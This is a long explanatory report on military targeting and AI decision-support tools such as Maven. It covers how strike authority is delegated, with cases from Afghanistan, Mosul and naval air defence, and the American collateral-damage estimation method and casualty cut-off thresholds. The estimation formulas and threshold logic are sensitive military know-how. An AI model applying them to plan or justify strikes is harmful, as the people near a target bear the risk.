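# Authority, lethality thresholds and trust in AI-assisted military operations

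## Strike decisions and the AI tools used in them

Targeting is the process by which an armed force chooses what to attack, ranks the targets and matches a weapon or other means to each. It is largely staff work, divided among intelligence analysts, weapons specialists, lawyers and commanders, and it passes between levels of command before anyone fires. Since 2017 the United States has built AI software into this process, and Ukraine, Israel and China have adopted or tested systems of their own. Most of this software finds objects in images, combines reports, or recommends a target, weapon or course of action. It does not fire weapons, and a person decides what to do after seeing its output.

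The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) gives a detailed public account of the American targeting process. Some of its definitions have since changed. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026), the Air Force reissued its own targeting doctrine on 1 May 2026 to incorporate updates from the joint text, including 50 revised definitions, and added requirements on mitigating civilian harm. A joint force commander leads the operation and commands land, air, maritime and special operations components, each with its own headquarters and fighting units. The theatre headquarters, called a combatant command, is above the joint force commander, followed by the Secretary of Defense and the President. A Joint Chiefs of Staff paper on joint fires describes guidance as coming from the top down and target development as working from the bottom up.

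### One target, from detection to assessment

Suppose a force suspects that the enemy keeps ammunition in a warehouse on the edge of a town. A drone, a satellite or a special forces team may detect the site first, but a detection only means that it deserves a closer look. Intelligence analysts, usually at a component headquarters, then open an electronic folder on the building, fix its position and establish what it is and what it does for the enemy. If a mistake seems likely, or the building may serve both soldiers and civilians, the joint force commander can ask national intelligence agencies to check the identification. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against requesting this check for every target because that would overload the agencies, and the commander does not have to accept an agency's doubts. An error at this stage carries through every later one. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence”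 in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) quotes a Pentagon manual's warning, set in bold type, that careless target development can have strategic repercussions for the United States and its allies.

The staff next nominate the warehouse, meaning they propose it for the target list. A validation board or similar body checks that a strike would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that set when, where and against whom units may use force. Staff also check the building against the no-strike list, a register of protected places such as hospitals, schools, embassies and religious sites. Places on that list are not targets. Some valid targets carry conditions. For example, the force may be barred from attacking them with cluster munitions, or may have to coordinate with a particular national agency first.

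Specialists called weaponeers, usually on the component's staff, calculate which weapon, and how many, would produce the desired damage. Their models use the target's size, shape and hardness, and the altitude, range and angle of the attack. Weaponeers normally offer several solutions for each aimpoint, ranked by effectiveness. The predictions hold only for the assumed conditions, and small changes in those conditions can make them inaccurate. They do not account for whether the aircraft will survive to release its weapon, which planners estimate separately.

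Every solution needs a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the civilian deaths and damage the strike will cause. Trained and certified staff at various echelons produce these estimates. The U.S. Air Force's *AFI14-417* (2026), an instruction on unit-level targeting, includes them in target development, so staff far below theatre headquarters can do this work. If the forecast exceeds the theatre's criteria for sensitive targets, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The legal adviser, called the staff judge advocate in the U.S. military, advises the commander on the law of war, the rules of engagement and any agreements with the host nation.

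The joint force commander then approves, rejects or amends the prioritised list of targets, or delegates that power. A draft list may hold more targets than the force can strike, so staff draw a line where they expect resources to run out. Orders go to a squadron, ship or artillery unit, which plans the mission in detail and confirms before firing that the target's identity and location still match the target folder. After the strike, the unit first reports whether the weapon hit. Intelligence and operations staff take longer to assess the damage, the munition's performance and the harm to civilians. They do not generally recommend a second strike based on the first report, although a confirmed miss may justify one.

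### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

The warehouse went through deliberate targeting, the process a force uses for strikes it plans in advance. This process is slow for aircraft. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) puts the lead time of the American joint air tasking cycle at 72 hours. If a rocket launcher drives out of the warehouse and prepares to fire, the force turns to dynamic targeting, which is used for targets that appear too late for the plan, usually within the current 24 hours.

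American doctrine divides dynamic targeting into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Fixing the launcher means confirming what it is and exactly where it is. The "target" step then compresses most of the work that took days for the warehouse: validation, the check against restrictions, the choice of weapon, the damage estimate and the approval. The Joint Chiefs of Staff demand the same general standard of diligence in both procedures. But they accept that staff may know a dynamic target in less detail at the time of the strike, provided there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements.

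The sequence can also involve fewer levels of command. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can perform nearly all of it, with a much shorter approval process. For the most urgent targets, doctrine favours giving authority to the command post that has the best information and can communicate directly with the crews. However, only the joint force commander may designate targets as "time-sensitive" in this way.

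Deliberate and dynamic targeting differ in how much time the staff have. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, in an edition that predates the 2026 reissue, warns against equating deliberate targeting with buildings and dynamic targeting with vehicles, since planners can schedule strikes on most mobile targets. It also gives the example of a bridge that a land commander wants destroyed at a set hour to trap the enemy. That strike is deliberate, but if the enemy moves faster than expected and is about to cross, the same bridge may need an immediate attack, which is dynamic. AI tools mainly save time, and a command can choose to use that time to run more checks on each target or to handle more targets.

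### Where AI enters: the Maven Smart System

The best-known American tool is the Maven Smart System. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), distinguishes it from Project Maven, the wider Pentagon programme that began in 2017. The Smart System is a software platform that the data company Palantir assembles, and it draws on Project Maven's image-recognition models and many other feeds. It reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS puts the present figure at roughly 80,000, but that number rests on Palantir's claim that the user base doubles every six months. NATO allies also use the platform, and in exercises an American corps used it to do work with about 20 people that had once taken about 2,000. CSIS relied on public demonstrations, press reports, a recent book and unpublished Palantir documents,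 so its account is a better guide to the platform's design than to how tired crews use it in war.

Maven shows users drone video, radar, intercepted signals, documents and the positions of friendly forces on a single map, in layers they can switch on and off. Combining sources this way is called data fusion. Before Maven, analysts consulted several disconnected systems, sometimes by collecting printouts from terminals in different places. The installation at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, took in 179 data sources in 2024.

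On top of this, computer-vision models search live drone and satellite video for objects that may be targets and draw a yellow box around each one on the user's screen. These models are attractive because there is so much imagery to review. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite firm, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's pictures. Human analysts remain responsible for checking the labels. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* also credits the system with telling friendly forces, enemies and civilians apart, but gives too little support for that claim. An image can show a truck, but whether the driver is a lawful target often depends on facts that aren't in the image.

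A user can turn a detection into a nominated target with a few clicks, which the Pentagon's chief AI officer describes as "left click, right click, left click" in a demonstration quoted in Truthdig's *Palantir’s ‘Workflow’ of AI-Directed Death*. The target then moves to another part of the program, where the user develops a course of action. A recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets that could carry out the strike, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can then choose one, order the strike from the same screen and watch the result on the same feeds. CSIS mentions civilian populations among the things a decision-maker needs to see. It does not describe where in this sequence the no-strike check, the collateral damage estimate or the legal adviser comes in, which a commander who buys or configures such a system would want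 to know.

AI tools rank targets as well as weapons, and the information they provide depends on the level of command. In Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's examples, a fires officer at a corps headquarters receives a prioritised list of likely threats and the units best able to engage them. A theatre commander receives information on unusual patterns in the adversary's behaviour, an assessment of the risk and suggestions for deterrence.

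Language models are a more recent addition. They answer questions in plain English, work through documents that users upload, look for patterns across thousands of image detections and help develop possible courses of action. A language model also helps users search a library of disclosure policy as they prepare the paperwork for sharing intelligence with allies. At the time of CSIS's account, these functions ran on Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic. The Pentagon had by then moved to remove Claude, after Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that restricted its use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons.

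### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

Maven is a decision-support system, meaning software that gathers, analyses or recommends while a person makes the formal decision. An autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Such weapons predate the current wave of AI by decades. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point to the Patriot and Aegis air defence systems of the 1980s, which could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically when operators switched them to that mode.

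The definitions are easy to tell apart on paper, but in use the difference depends on what the person does. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list six functions of an AI decision-support system: ingesting data, generating insights for each user, letting users build their own displays, sharing one body of knowledge among them, connecting to existing systems and automating the steps that carry out a decision. The last can include writing target assignments or execution orders in the right format and sending them to the unit concerned. A user might therefore receive the detection, the priority, the proposed aircraft and the drafted order from the same software, with a few seconds to respond and no other view of the target. The user's click to approve the order would satisfy the definition of decision support but add little of the user's own judgement.

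The confirmation click still has some value, since the user can refuse. Automatic engagement can also involve human judgement. An operator who switches Aegis to automatic mode while missiles are approaching has made a decision in advance about a whole class of targets. That decision may be better informed than a hurried confirmation of a single recommendation.

The distinction matters in official policy. The Pentagon's directive on human judgement over the use of force applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site. This leaves it unclear how far the directive covers software that only recommends. Practice may also be shifting. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, wrote that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. Wondrasek (2026), in *Who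 Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, reports that the following month the Pentagon approved changes to its targeting doctrine that include "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". He reads this as the end of the assumption that a human always pulls the trigger. The quoted phrase is not enough to support that reading, because "actions" could also include redirecting a drone's camera.

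Loose use of the term "AI" makes such disputes harder to settle. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that military AI covers so many kinds of system that criticism of one does not always apply to another. They distinguish between software that processes intelligence, software that nominates targets, weapons that take over only in the last stretch of flight, weapons that act alone throughout an engagement, swarms, and logistics and office tools. One of their cases is Clearview AI's facial-recognition system, which the company built from pictures scraped from the internet, a practice of uncertain legality. That objection does not apply to a program that compares aircraft by fuel and distance. Similarly, automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite reasons to doubt it, can affect the use of tools whose output a person reviews, but not a munition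 that has lost its radio link and picks its own target, because nobody is reviewing its choice.

The advice is sound, but a platform like Maven complicates it because the tools feed one another. A false yellow box from the image model can become a false entry in a ranking and then an unqualified claim in a summary. An objection to the image model then also applies to the summary, so a critic has to trace how outputs pass between the tools as well as name the component. Wood and colleagues concede that a system's design rarely shows whether its use is permissible, and that the context and limits of use usually matter more.

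### What a force has to settle

*Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, recommends that armed forces buying targeting software also change their procedures and how they delegate authority. It also recommends keeping legal safeguards robust as targeting accelerates.

A force has to decide which strikes each level of command may authorise before a target appears. A junior commander might reasonably order a strike on a launcher in open country, but someone more senior should decide if the same launcher is beside a school.

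How far each echelon can trust an AI tool's output depends partly on whether it can check that output. A drone crew can compare the yellow box marking a detection with the image underneath, but a corps headquarters may see only a ranked list that software has produced from thousands of such boxes.

Allies that act on each other's intelligence do not all define "target" the same way. NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, defines a target as any area, structure, object, person or group against which a force can use a capability to create physical or psychological effects. The United States has entered a reservation because it counts only entities or objects that perform a function for the adversary. An entry on one ally's target list may therefore fall outside another's definition, even if the underlying intelligence is right.

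## Who may authorise a strike

Engagement authority is the power to order a strike on a given kind of target. It belongs to a post, such as the command of a division or a strike cell, and passes to whoever next holds that post.

### From the head of government to the unit

The head of government sets the war's aims and decides which kinds of target need a political decision. The defence minister turns this into directives for the armed forces. In Britain, according to RUSI, a Targeting and Effects Directive defines the targets and the posts that may take each decision. The theatre commander delegates authority to approve strikes to subordinate headquarters, which pass some of it to units. No level can delegate more authority than it has received, but each can add restrictions.

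Control of a unit is separate from permission to use force. The Joint Staff J7's *Authorities* (2016), a Pentagon training paper, explains that a commander can transfer "operational control", the power to organise forces and assign their tasks, to a subordinate. Permission to use force comes through the rules of engagement and the chain of command. A brigade may therefore fly an armed drone and still need the division's approval to fire. Commanders who want wider permission can request supplementary rules from higher headquarters, with a justification. The National Defense University lists a newer edition of the paper, dated May 2026, so some details may have changed.

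A commander has three ways to handle a decision that a subordinate could take:

- **Withholding** means keeping the decision. If a division withholds strikes on bridges, a brigade that sees enemy trucks crossing one has to call the division.
- **Delegation** means giving the decision to a subordinate post, whose holder then judges each case.
- **Delegation in advance** means setting conditions beforehand. A unit, or a machine that the unit has switched on, may then fire at any target that meets them.

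A delegation order has to be precise enough for a tired duty officer to apply. Suppose a division wants its brigades to deal with rocket launchers like the one that drove out of the warehouse. Its order might contain these terms:

| Term | Example | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Area | North of the river, outside the town | The risk to civilians changes at the edge of the town |
| Period | 72 hours from midnight | Front lines move and residents return |
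| Target type | Rocket launchers, but not their supply trucks | Crews might otherwise stretch the permission to similar vehicles |
| Weapon | Guided artillery shells | A larger weapon could endanger buildings nearby |
| Conditions | A drone has the launcher in view and the no-strike check is clear | The brigade needs current evidence for each strike |
| Further delegation | To battalion commanders, but no lower | The division needs to know who is deciding |

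The order should also specify whether permission to strike continues if the radio link fails. Otherwise one brigade may assume that its permission has lapsed while its neighbour carries on firing. Joint Staff J7 recommends supplementing legal advice with an authorities matrix, a chart that tracks who may approve what. J7 also warns that delegation carries risk, and that a shared understanding of the limits matters more as approval moves down the chain of command.

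### Self-defence

American units do not need delegated authority to defend themselves. Joint Staff J7 describes unit self-defence as an authority and a responsibility that commanders always have, and guidance from a superior does not remove it. Troops under attack might die if they had to wait for permission to respond.

A unit that has the right to fire may still have good reason not to. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* gives an example from Afghanistan in 2010. Houston Cantwell, now a retired brigadier general, was leading two F-16s above an American convoy when it came under fire from four directions in a town. The rules allowed him to bomb the buildings, but he and his wingman held back because 500-pound bombs would also have destroyed neighbouring houses and the enemy fire did not seem to be hitting anything. A gunship with more suitable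 weapons arrived 15 minutes later and destroyed the firing positions.

Units can also use the exemption to get around the approval system. In 2021 the New York Times, citing current and former officials, reported that Talon Anvil, a secret American strike cell fighting Islamic State in Syria, had avoided the checks on offensive strikes by labelling strikes as self-defence. If the account is right, the cell did not need anyone to delegate authority to it for strikes it labelled this way.

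Tighter control can increase the temptation to call a strike defensive. If an offensive strike takes hours to approve and a defensive one needs no approval, a crew has a reason to read hostile intent into an ambiguous movement. A headquarters that reserves more decisions for itself and then sees the share of "defensive" strikes rise should ask whether the threat has changed or crews are only labelling strikes differently.

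### Holding authority high: Afghanistan, 2001

The usual argument for central control is that a small strike can have large political consequences. The Australian Defence Force's *ADDP 3.14 Targeting* (2022) gives this as the reason the country's most senior officer needs to see and control the targeting process.

The United States kept extremely centralised control over strikes at the start of the war in Afghanistan. David Deptula, a retired lieutenant general who led air operations in the war's early years, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that his forces could not drop a bomb anywhere in the country without approval from the four-star general in charge of Central Command. He said restrictive rules of engagement once led the United States to pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar and his associates, and suggested that people died as a result.

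This is one participant's recollection, and Deptula is a critic of the restrictions. He also conflates two problems that need different remedies. Delegation might have helped if the general's answer came too late, but not if the rules forbade the strike, because a junior officer under the same rules would also have had to refuse. The magazine's account doesn't make clear which happened.

Deptula's second example has the same difficulty. In 2015, planners told him that approval for a target in Syria could take more than 45 days. He attributes the delay to a requirement that, for some targets, it be completely certain there would be no collateral damage. Delegating approval to a colonel would not have made that certainty any easier to reach.

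### Delegating: Mosul, 2017

In December 2016, during the battle for Mosul, the American-led coalition loosened its approval procedures for strikes in Iraq. The Cipher Brief described the change as a delegation of authority to use force. Officials and critics later disagreed about how much had changed. General Joseph Votel, the head of Central Command, told Congress that "we have not relaxed the rules of engagement" (Air & Space Forces Magazine). Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, the coalition's top American general, spoke of "relatively minor adjustments" and denied that they had caused the rise in civilian deaths (The Washington Times, 2017).

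These statements can all be true. Business Insider's *The Pentagon says its rules of engagement haven't changed* pointed out that the rules on when troops may fire could stay the same while the process for carrying out air strikes changed. A lower-level commander can apply the same rules faster than a general can.

Air Force Times' *With 500 bombs a week, Mosul airstrikes mark the most kinetic phase* (2017) reported that coalition aircraft had dropped more than 500 guided weapons a week over Mosul in March, and 605 in one week. On the morning of 17 March, one of those weapons hit a house in the al-Jadidah district where more than 100 civilians were sheltering.

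According to the military investigation summarised in Isler (2017), *Executive Summary of the Investigation of the Alleged Civilian Casualty Incident*, Iraqi observers asked for a strike on two snipers who were firing at Iraqi troops from the second storey. The Iraqi battalion and brigade commanders endorsed the request. An Iraqi air controller and coalition advisers then prepared it and sent it to the coalition's strike cell in Erbil, northern Iraq. The cell's commander, the Target Engagement Authority, identified the snipers, chose a 500-pound bomb with a delayed fuse and approved the strike.

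Isler concluded that the bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had stored in the building. The building collapsed, killing 101 civilians inside, and four more died next door. The strike cell had expected the bomb to damage only the second floor, and later analysis estimated that the bomb alone would have damaged at most 16 to 20% of the structure. Isler found that the officer did not know about the civilians or the explosives, and that the strike complied with the law of war and the rules of engagement.

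The summary shows that a strike-cell commander held the authority. It does not show that he or she would have lacked it three months earlier, because it does not give the officer's rank or mention the December change. Senior officers still had some part in the process. In a military record from January 2017, released through Airwars (2022), a commanding general approved a target and sent it to another strike cell, which revised the weapon plan to suit the assets available.

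A more senior officer who received the same report before the al-Jadidah strike would have known no more than the cell did. Iraqi soldiers had held the same line for three days, with the building in view, and had not seen the families go in. But coalition surveillance had shown fighters forcing families out of their homes in the district, and a reviewer with more time might have asked where those families had gone.

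Staff in Erbil were short of time. The bomb was the sixth of 81 weapon engagements in support of the Iraqi force that day, an average of one every 18 minutes if spread over 24 hours. Another record published by Airwars shows that the Erbil centre held engagement authority on 25 May for seven strikes comprising 34 engagements. Delegation let the coalition keep up with the battle, but it left one command post to handle the whole workload.

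Air Force Times identifies Isler as the deputy commander for air in the coalition's land headquarters, and he addressed his report to the commander of that headquarters. His account of the approval chain is detailed and there is little reason to doubt it, but his judgement that nobody could have foreseen the result deserves more scrutiny because he was assessing his own command.

### Delegating in advance: air and missile defence

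A missile flying at three times the speed of sound covers about a kilometre a second. Even a captain standing beside the operator may be too slow to authorise a response, so the decision has to come before the attack.

*Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), written by a naval officer at the Naval War College, describes how the US Navy's Aegis system can engage targets under rules set in advance. Before a deployment, the crew collects data on the likely threats in the region and writes "doctrine statements", which are if-then rules for the ship's computer. The rules sort each radar contact by its position, course, speed and type, and by whether it returns a friendly identification signal. A simple rule might have the computer engage any fast, low object that is heading for the ship and gives no friendly signal.

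A doctrine statement is a delegation order that a computer can apply. It specifies the target type and the conditions. The crew is supposed to update it when the ship moves to a new region, because a rule written for one coast may give wrong results for traffic off another.

In practice the Navy usually keeps a person between detection and launch. The keyed Fire Inhibit Switch disables the missile launchers until someone turns it. The crew members Montgomery interviewed explained that they regard the decision to kill as the captain's responsibility and do not trust the radar enough, since weather and coastlines can produce false contacts or hide real ones.

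The US Army made a different choice with Patriot, the land-based counterpart to Aegis. In Iraq in 2003, relatively junior crews supervised Patriot in an automatic mode until friendly-fire deaths led commanders to require human approval. Montgomery attributes the original difference to the systems' missions. Patriot crews were at war, defending a limited area against a known type of missile. An Aegis ship faces many kinds of threat and often sails near foreign forces in peacetime, when a mistaken launch could start a conflict.

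She argues that the Navy's practice is too demanding for a captain who has only seconds to react. Her argument is persuasive for a ship under a mass missile attack, but much less so for one patrolling among airliners and fishing boats in peacetime. The captain can adjust the delegation to the situation by changing the rules or turning the key, and this decision deserves at least as much care as the decision to fire.

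Advance delegation may spread beyond air defence. RUSI describes a drone that investigates a target found by satellite and sends the coordinates to an artillery unit with no human involvement. The only human judgement about that strike would be made beforehand, when someone set the conditions for it. Air-defence crews can watch for incoming objects, but a launcher parked in a village may look much like other vehicles and has civilians around it.

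### What AI changes

Higher headquarters used to have a practical reason to withhold strike authority, because they had the information. AI tools weaken that reason. Palantir's Collateral Concern Check, which Air & Space Forces Magazine saw demonstrated, searches a chosen radius around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and homes. It always checks the no-strike list, and users can add other data, such as phone locations and recent photographs. With such a tool, a brigade could run a check that once depended on specialists at a higher headquarters.

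The user also chooses the radius, the additional data and the number of checks. A hurried brigade could search 100 metres where its division would have searched 500. A commander who delegates authority based on such a check therefore needs to specify these settings in the order. Information also reaches the lower levels unevenly. RUSI notes that British brigades in close combat still receive most of their analysis of radio and radar signals from division.

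The same networks carry live video of engagements up to theatre commanders, who will be tempted to make the decisions themselves, particularly after a strike has gone wrong. RUSI finds that commanders, civil servants and ministers became used to close involvement in sensitive operations during the campaigns against terrorism. One British defence official told its researchers that social media now shows the damage from a strike immediately, leading to demands that ministers answer for it.

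A commander who can see every engagement does not necessarily have time to judge each one. *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, from JAPCC, a military air-power centre linked to NATO, claims that AI and cloud computing could raise targeting capacity more than tenfold without additional targeting staff. If the number of commanders also stayed the same, each would have a tenth of the time per target. A better use of the live view is to supervise how brigades use the authority delegated to them. A theatre commander who notices a brigade striking too close to a town can narrow its area or cancel its permission without restricting the other brigades.

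AI can also shift influence without anyone changing an order. Watson argues in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality* that algorithms increasingly determine what a commander sees and which options look feasible, even when the commander's formal authority is intact. Her chapter is a conceptual argument and does not measure the effect, but a planned system promoted by NATO Allied Command Transformation illustrates how it could arise. The system would reduce 10,000 potential targets to a ranked list of 1,000. The commander would choose from that list, but the software, and whoever set its priorities, would already have set aside the other 9,000. Someone in the chain of command therefore needs to be responsible for those priorities as well as for the strikes.

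### How far European forces should delegate

RUSI argues that in a large war European governments will have to pass authority for most strikes, especially "dynamic" strikes on targets that appear unexpectedly, to mid-level or even junior commanders, mainly because there will be so many strikes. Counter-terrorism forces might plan one operation every few weeks and carry out a few dynamic strikes a day, while a war with Russia could bring hundreds of strikes daily. In February 2026, according to some reports that RUSI cites, American forces struck Iran nearly 900 times in 12 hours. That is about one strike every 48 seconds, too fast for a minister to consider each one.

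Communications are the other reason. An article from the Marine Corps Association (2025) points out that American forces in recent wars could call headquarters for advice or permission because no enemy could cut the link. It expects units in a major war to limit their radio signals and to lose contact at times. While out of contact, a unit cannot get headquarters to authorise a strike.

This advice is older than the current AI tools. US Joint Forces Command, which the Pentagon has since disbanded, told commanders to delegate until they were "uncomfortably decentralized", according to Inside Defense.

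RUSI acknowledges that junior commanders will sometimes cause serious civilian harm or provoke the enemy into escalating, and that ministers will bear the political consequences of actions they did not control. It sees habit as a bigger obstacle than procedure, since existing British and NATO processes already allow for delegation. It asks ministers to accept more risk, or at least to set more precise limits. Fujitsu, Leonardo, Systematic and Thales, all of which sell technology to armed forces, supported the research. RUSI says it kept its independence, and its doubts about faster targeting do little to promote the sponsors' products.

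Some of the best arguments for keeping authority at higher levels of command come from the same paper. Brigades are acquiring weapons that reach the headquarters and supply depots once left to divisions and corps, so a local decision can have effects across the campaign. A brigade might destroy a mobile phone mast because enemy drones use it, unaware that friendly troops or civilians depend on it too. Some evidence from Ukraine suggests that hunting drone crews can draw reconnaissance away from more valuable targets, such as supply hubs. Poorly connected allies could also fire scarce missiles at the same target twice.

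These problems concern targets whose destruction affects people or plans that the local commander cannot see, so they do not require a minister to approve a strike on a rocket launcher in an empty field. RUSI accepts that ministers and senior officials will keep decisions on very sensitive targets, so the two sides differ mainly over how many targets should count as very sensitive.

The volume of decisions is a reason to keep the list of targets reserved for ministers short. Ministers who reserve hundreds of decisions a day will end up approving them unread, or will hold up strikes that soldiers under fire need. But a short list is safe only if junior commanders can recognise a target that belongs on it, and RUSI has no figures on how often they would miss one. A force could measure this in exercises by mixing phone masts, bridges and occupied houses in with the launchers, and counting how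 many of the masts, bridges and houses a brigade refers upwards when targets arrive every few minutes.

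## How lethality thresholds send a decision to a higher commander

A lethality threshold is a limit above which a commander must refer a strike to someone more senior. Forces write these limits into the rules of engagement or delegation orders. A single strike can cross several thresholds.

The most familiar threshold is a number of expected civilian deaths. Staff take the expected number for a strike from the collateral damage estimate. Other thresholds depend on the type of target. A strike on an enemy leader may need senior approval because of its political consequences, even if no civilians are nearby. So may a strike on a dual-use site, such as a power station that supplies both a military base and a town.

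A place on the no-strike list has to come off the list before anyone can attack it. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), the decision to remove it normally belonged to the theatre commander or a designated representative. If the enemy stored weapons in a hospital, the hospital could lose its protection, but only after the enemy had ignored a warning. Commanders could attack a building without taking it off the list if the strike was urgent or troops were taking fire from it.

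A threshold can also depend on the type of weapon. A division might let its brigades fire guided shells but keep the decision to use cluster munitions, because unexploded bomblets can kill civilians long after the battle.

These limits determine who decides on a strike, not whether it is lawful. A division with authority for up to five expected civilian deaths would still break the law by killing three civilians to hit a lone sentry, because the law of war forbids civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. A strike expected to kill ten might be lawful if it stopped an attack on a city, but the division would need the theatre commander's approval.

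### The American estimate, level by level

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) and the 2009 edition of the same instruction give the fullest public descriptions of the American method for estimating collateral damage. Both have since been replaced. A Joint Chiefs of Staff course syllabus for August 2026 cites an edition dated 31 July 2024, so some details will have changed. The course qualifies an analyst in five days, including 12 hours of practical exercises.

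Analysts start with the collateral effects radius, the distance within which a weapon poses an unacceptable risk to civilians or their buildings. It combines the reach of the explosion with two errors: how far the weapon may land from the aimpoint, and how far the aimpoint may be from the real target. Each error is the radius of a circle that contains 90% of cases. To combine the errors, analysts take the square root of the sum of their squares, so errors of 6 and 8 metres give a total error of 10 metres.

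They then draw the radius around the target and look for anything civilian inside it. If they find nothing, the result is "low" and they can stop. Otherwise it is "high", and they go to the next level, where they consider a narrower choice of weapons.

| Level | What analysts examine | What a "low" result allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The target's identity and use, and any civilian or hazardous site within one radius that covers nearly every conventional weapon | Almost any conventional weapon |
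| 2 | The same surroundings, with the largest radius for precision-guided weapons | Most precision-guided weapons of the type assessed |
| 3 | The distance to the nearest civilian object, compared with the radius for a particular warhead and fuze | That warhead, or one with a smaller radius |
| 4 | The strength of nearby buildings, usually with the bomb set to explode underground or inside the target | That warhead with the same fuze setting and, in the 2009 edition, a set direction of attack |
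| 5 | The number of people likely to be in the affected area | A strike within the casualty limit |

A "low" result still carries some risk. At the first three levels, it means a less than 10% chance of a serious or fatal wound to a person standing in the open in summer clothing. At Level 4, it means less than 1% structural damage to neighbouring buildings. Analysts at that level assume that civilians are indoors and that falling walls and debris would cause most of the deaths. They have to account separately for predictable outdoor crowds, such as those at a football match.

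Dual-use targets always need a Level 5 estimate. In the 2009 edition, analysts counted everyone inside a dual-use building as a civilian, while the 2015 edition let them use more specific intelligence. Chemical plants and other sites that could release a toxic cloud need separate modelling and may require approval in Washington even when the ordinary estimate is low.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff give this formula for each building or outdoor area at Level 5:

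**Expected casualties = (affected area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor**

The casualty factor is 1 for people outdoors and for any building that reaches into the inner half of the weapon's radius. It is 0.25 for a building that reaches only the outer half. The population figures come from regional tables for day, night and special events, unless the analyst has better information about the place.

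Suppose a block of flats stands beside the warehouse from the earlier example. The outer half of the radius covers 4,000 square feet of its floors, and the table gives four people per 1,000 square feet at night. The estimate is 4 × 4 × 0.25, or 4 casualties. If the daytime figure is one person per 1,000 square feet, the estimate for a strike at noon is 1. But if a corner of the block lies within the inner half, the factor rises from 0.25 to 1 and the night estimate rises to 16. A commander who sees only an estimate of 4 would not know that moving the aimpoint a few metres could have quadrupled it.

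Casualties in this method include the wounded, but news reports and political debate often treat the total as a number of deaths. The Joint Chiefs warn against presenting the total as an expected casualty count, because the population tables and weapon data are uncertain.

### What the estimate leaves out

Both editions assume the weapon works properly. They also leave out people whose presence analysts cannot reasonably predict, such as pedestrians and passing drivers. The method requires no estimate for tank guns and most aircraft cannon, because the danger comes mainly from where the rounds land.

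The 2015 edition added a warning that the method does not account for secondary explosions, such as those from stored ammunition. Military investigators of the al-Jadidah strike attributed the building's collapse to such an explosion.

Old images are another weakness. The 2009 edition required images no more than 90 days old, or 180 days if nothing suggested that the area had changed. Under the 2015 edition, analysts were to warn the commander if they could not meet the 90-day standard. Even a 30-day-old image would not show families who moved into a school last week.

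The most serious gap is that the estimate depends on staff having identified the target correctly. Both editions note that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentification. If staff mistake a family home for a command post, they don't count the family as civilians. The estimate could then be zero, and the most junior commander could approve the strike. A false identification by an AI tool would have the same effect if nobody caught it.

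Estimates are also weaker when time is short. In dynamic targeting, air controllers, artillery observers or aircrew may make a "field" estimate, usually by voice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this a degraded mode that can increase the risk. They say that someone in the approval chain should be a certified analyst and that field staff should not normally attempt Level 4. A force that uses AI to find more fleeting targets may therefore rely more often on its least thorough estimates.

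### The casualty cut-off value

The United States called its numerical limit the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, and the rules of engagement for each operation set the figure. Under the 2009 method, a casualty estimate at or below that figure was classed as "low". A strike with a higher estimate needed approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless orders delegated that authority.

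For the Iraq war that began in 2003, most accounts put the threshold at 30 civilian deaths. WBUR (2016) cites American documents released by WikiLeaks for this figure. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon intelligence analyst, said in an interview quoted in Business Insider's *After the Iraq invasion, the Pentagon thought it was worth killing up to 29 civilians* that planners could accept up to 29 civilian deaths in a strike on Saddam Hussein, but had to go to Rumsfeld or Bush at 30.

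Common Dreams (2009) reproduces a Senate question from John Kerry that puts the threshold at 50 deaths. The question cites a July 2003 New York Times article, but that article gave the threshold as more than 30 deaths and reported that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes. The 50 in Kerry's question is probably the number of strikes, mistaken for the threshold.

According to the Times, Rumsfeld approved all of those strikes. Business Insider reports that Andrew Cockburn's book *Kill Chain* also found that officials almost always agreed to such strikes on important targets. The threshold may still have led planners to drop strikes they expected Rumsfeld to refuse, or to change the weapon to bring the estimate below 30. But the record gives little evidence that senior review alone stops many strikes.

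A casualty limit also doesn't account for the chance that the target is absent. Human Rights Watch's 2003 report *Off Target*, excerpted in a casebook from the International Committee of the Red Cross, found that many civilian casualties of the air war came from attacks on senior Iraqi leaders. None of the 50 acknowledged attacks killed its intended target. Planners had relied partly on satellite-phone positions that were accurate only to within about 100 metres. An official asked to accept 30 deaths needed to know how uncertain the target's location was as much as they needed the casualty estimate.

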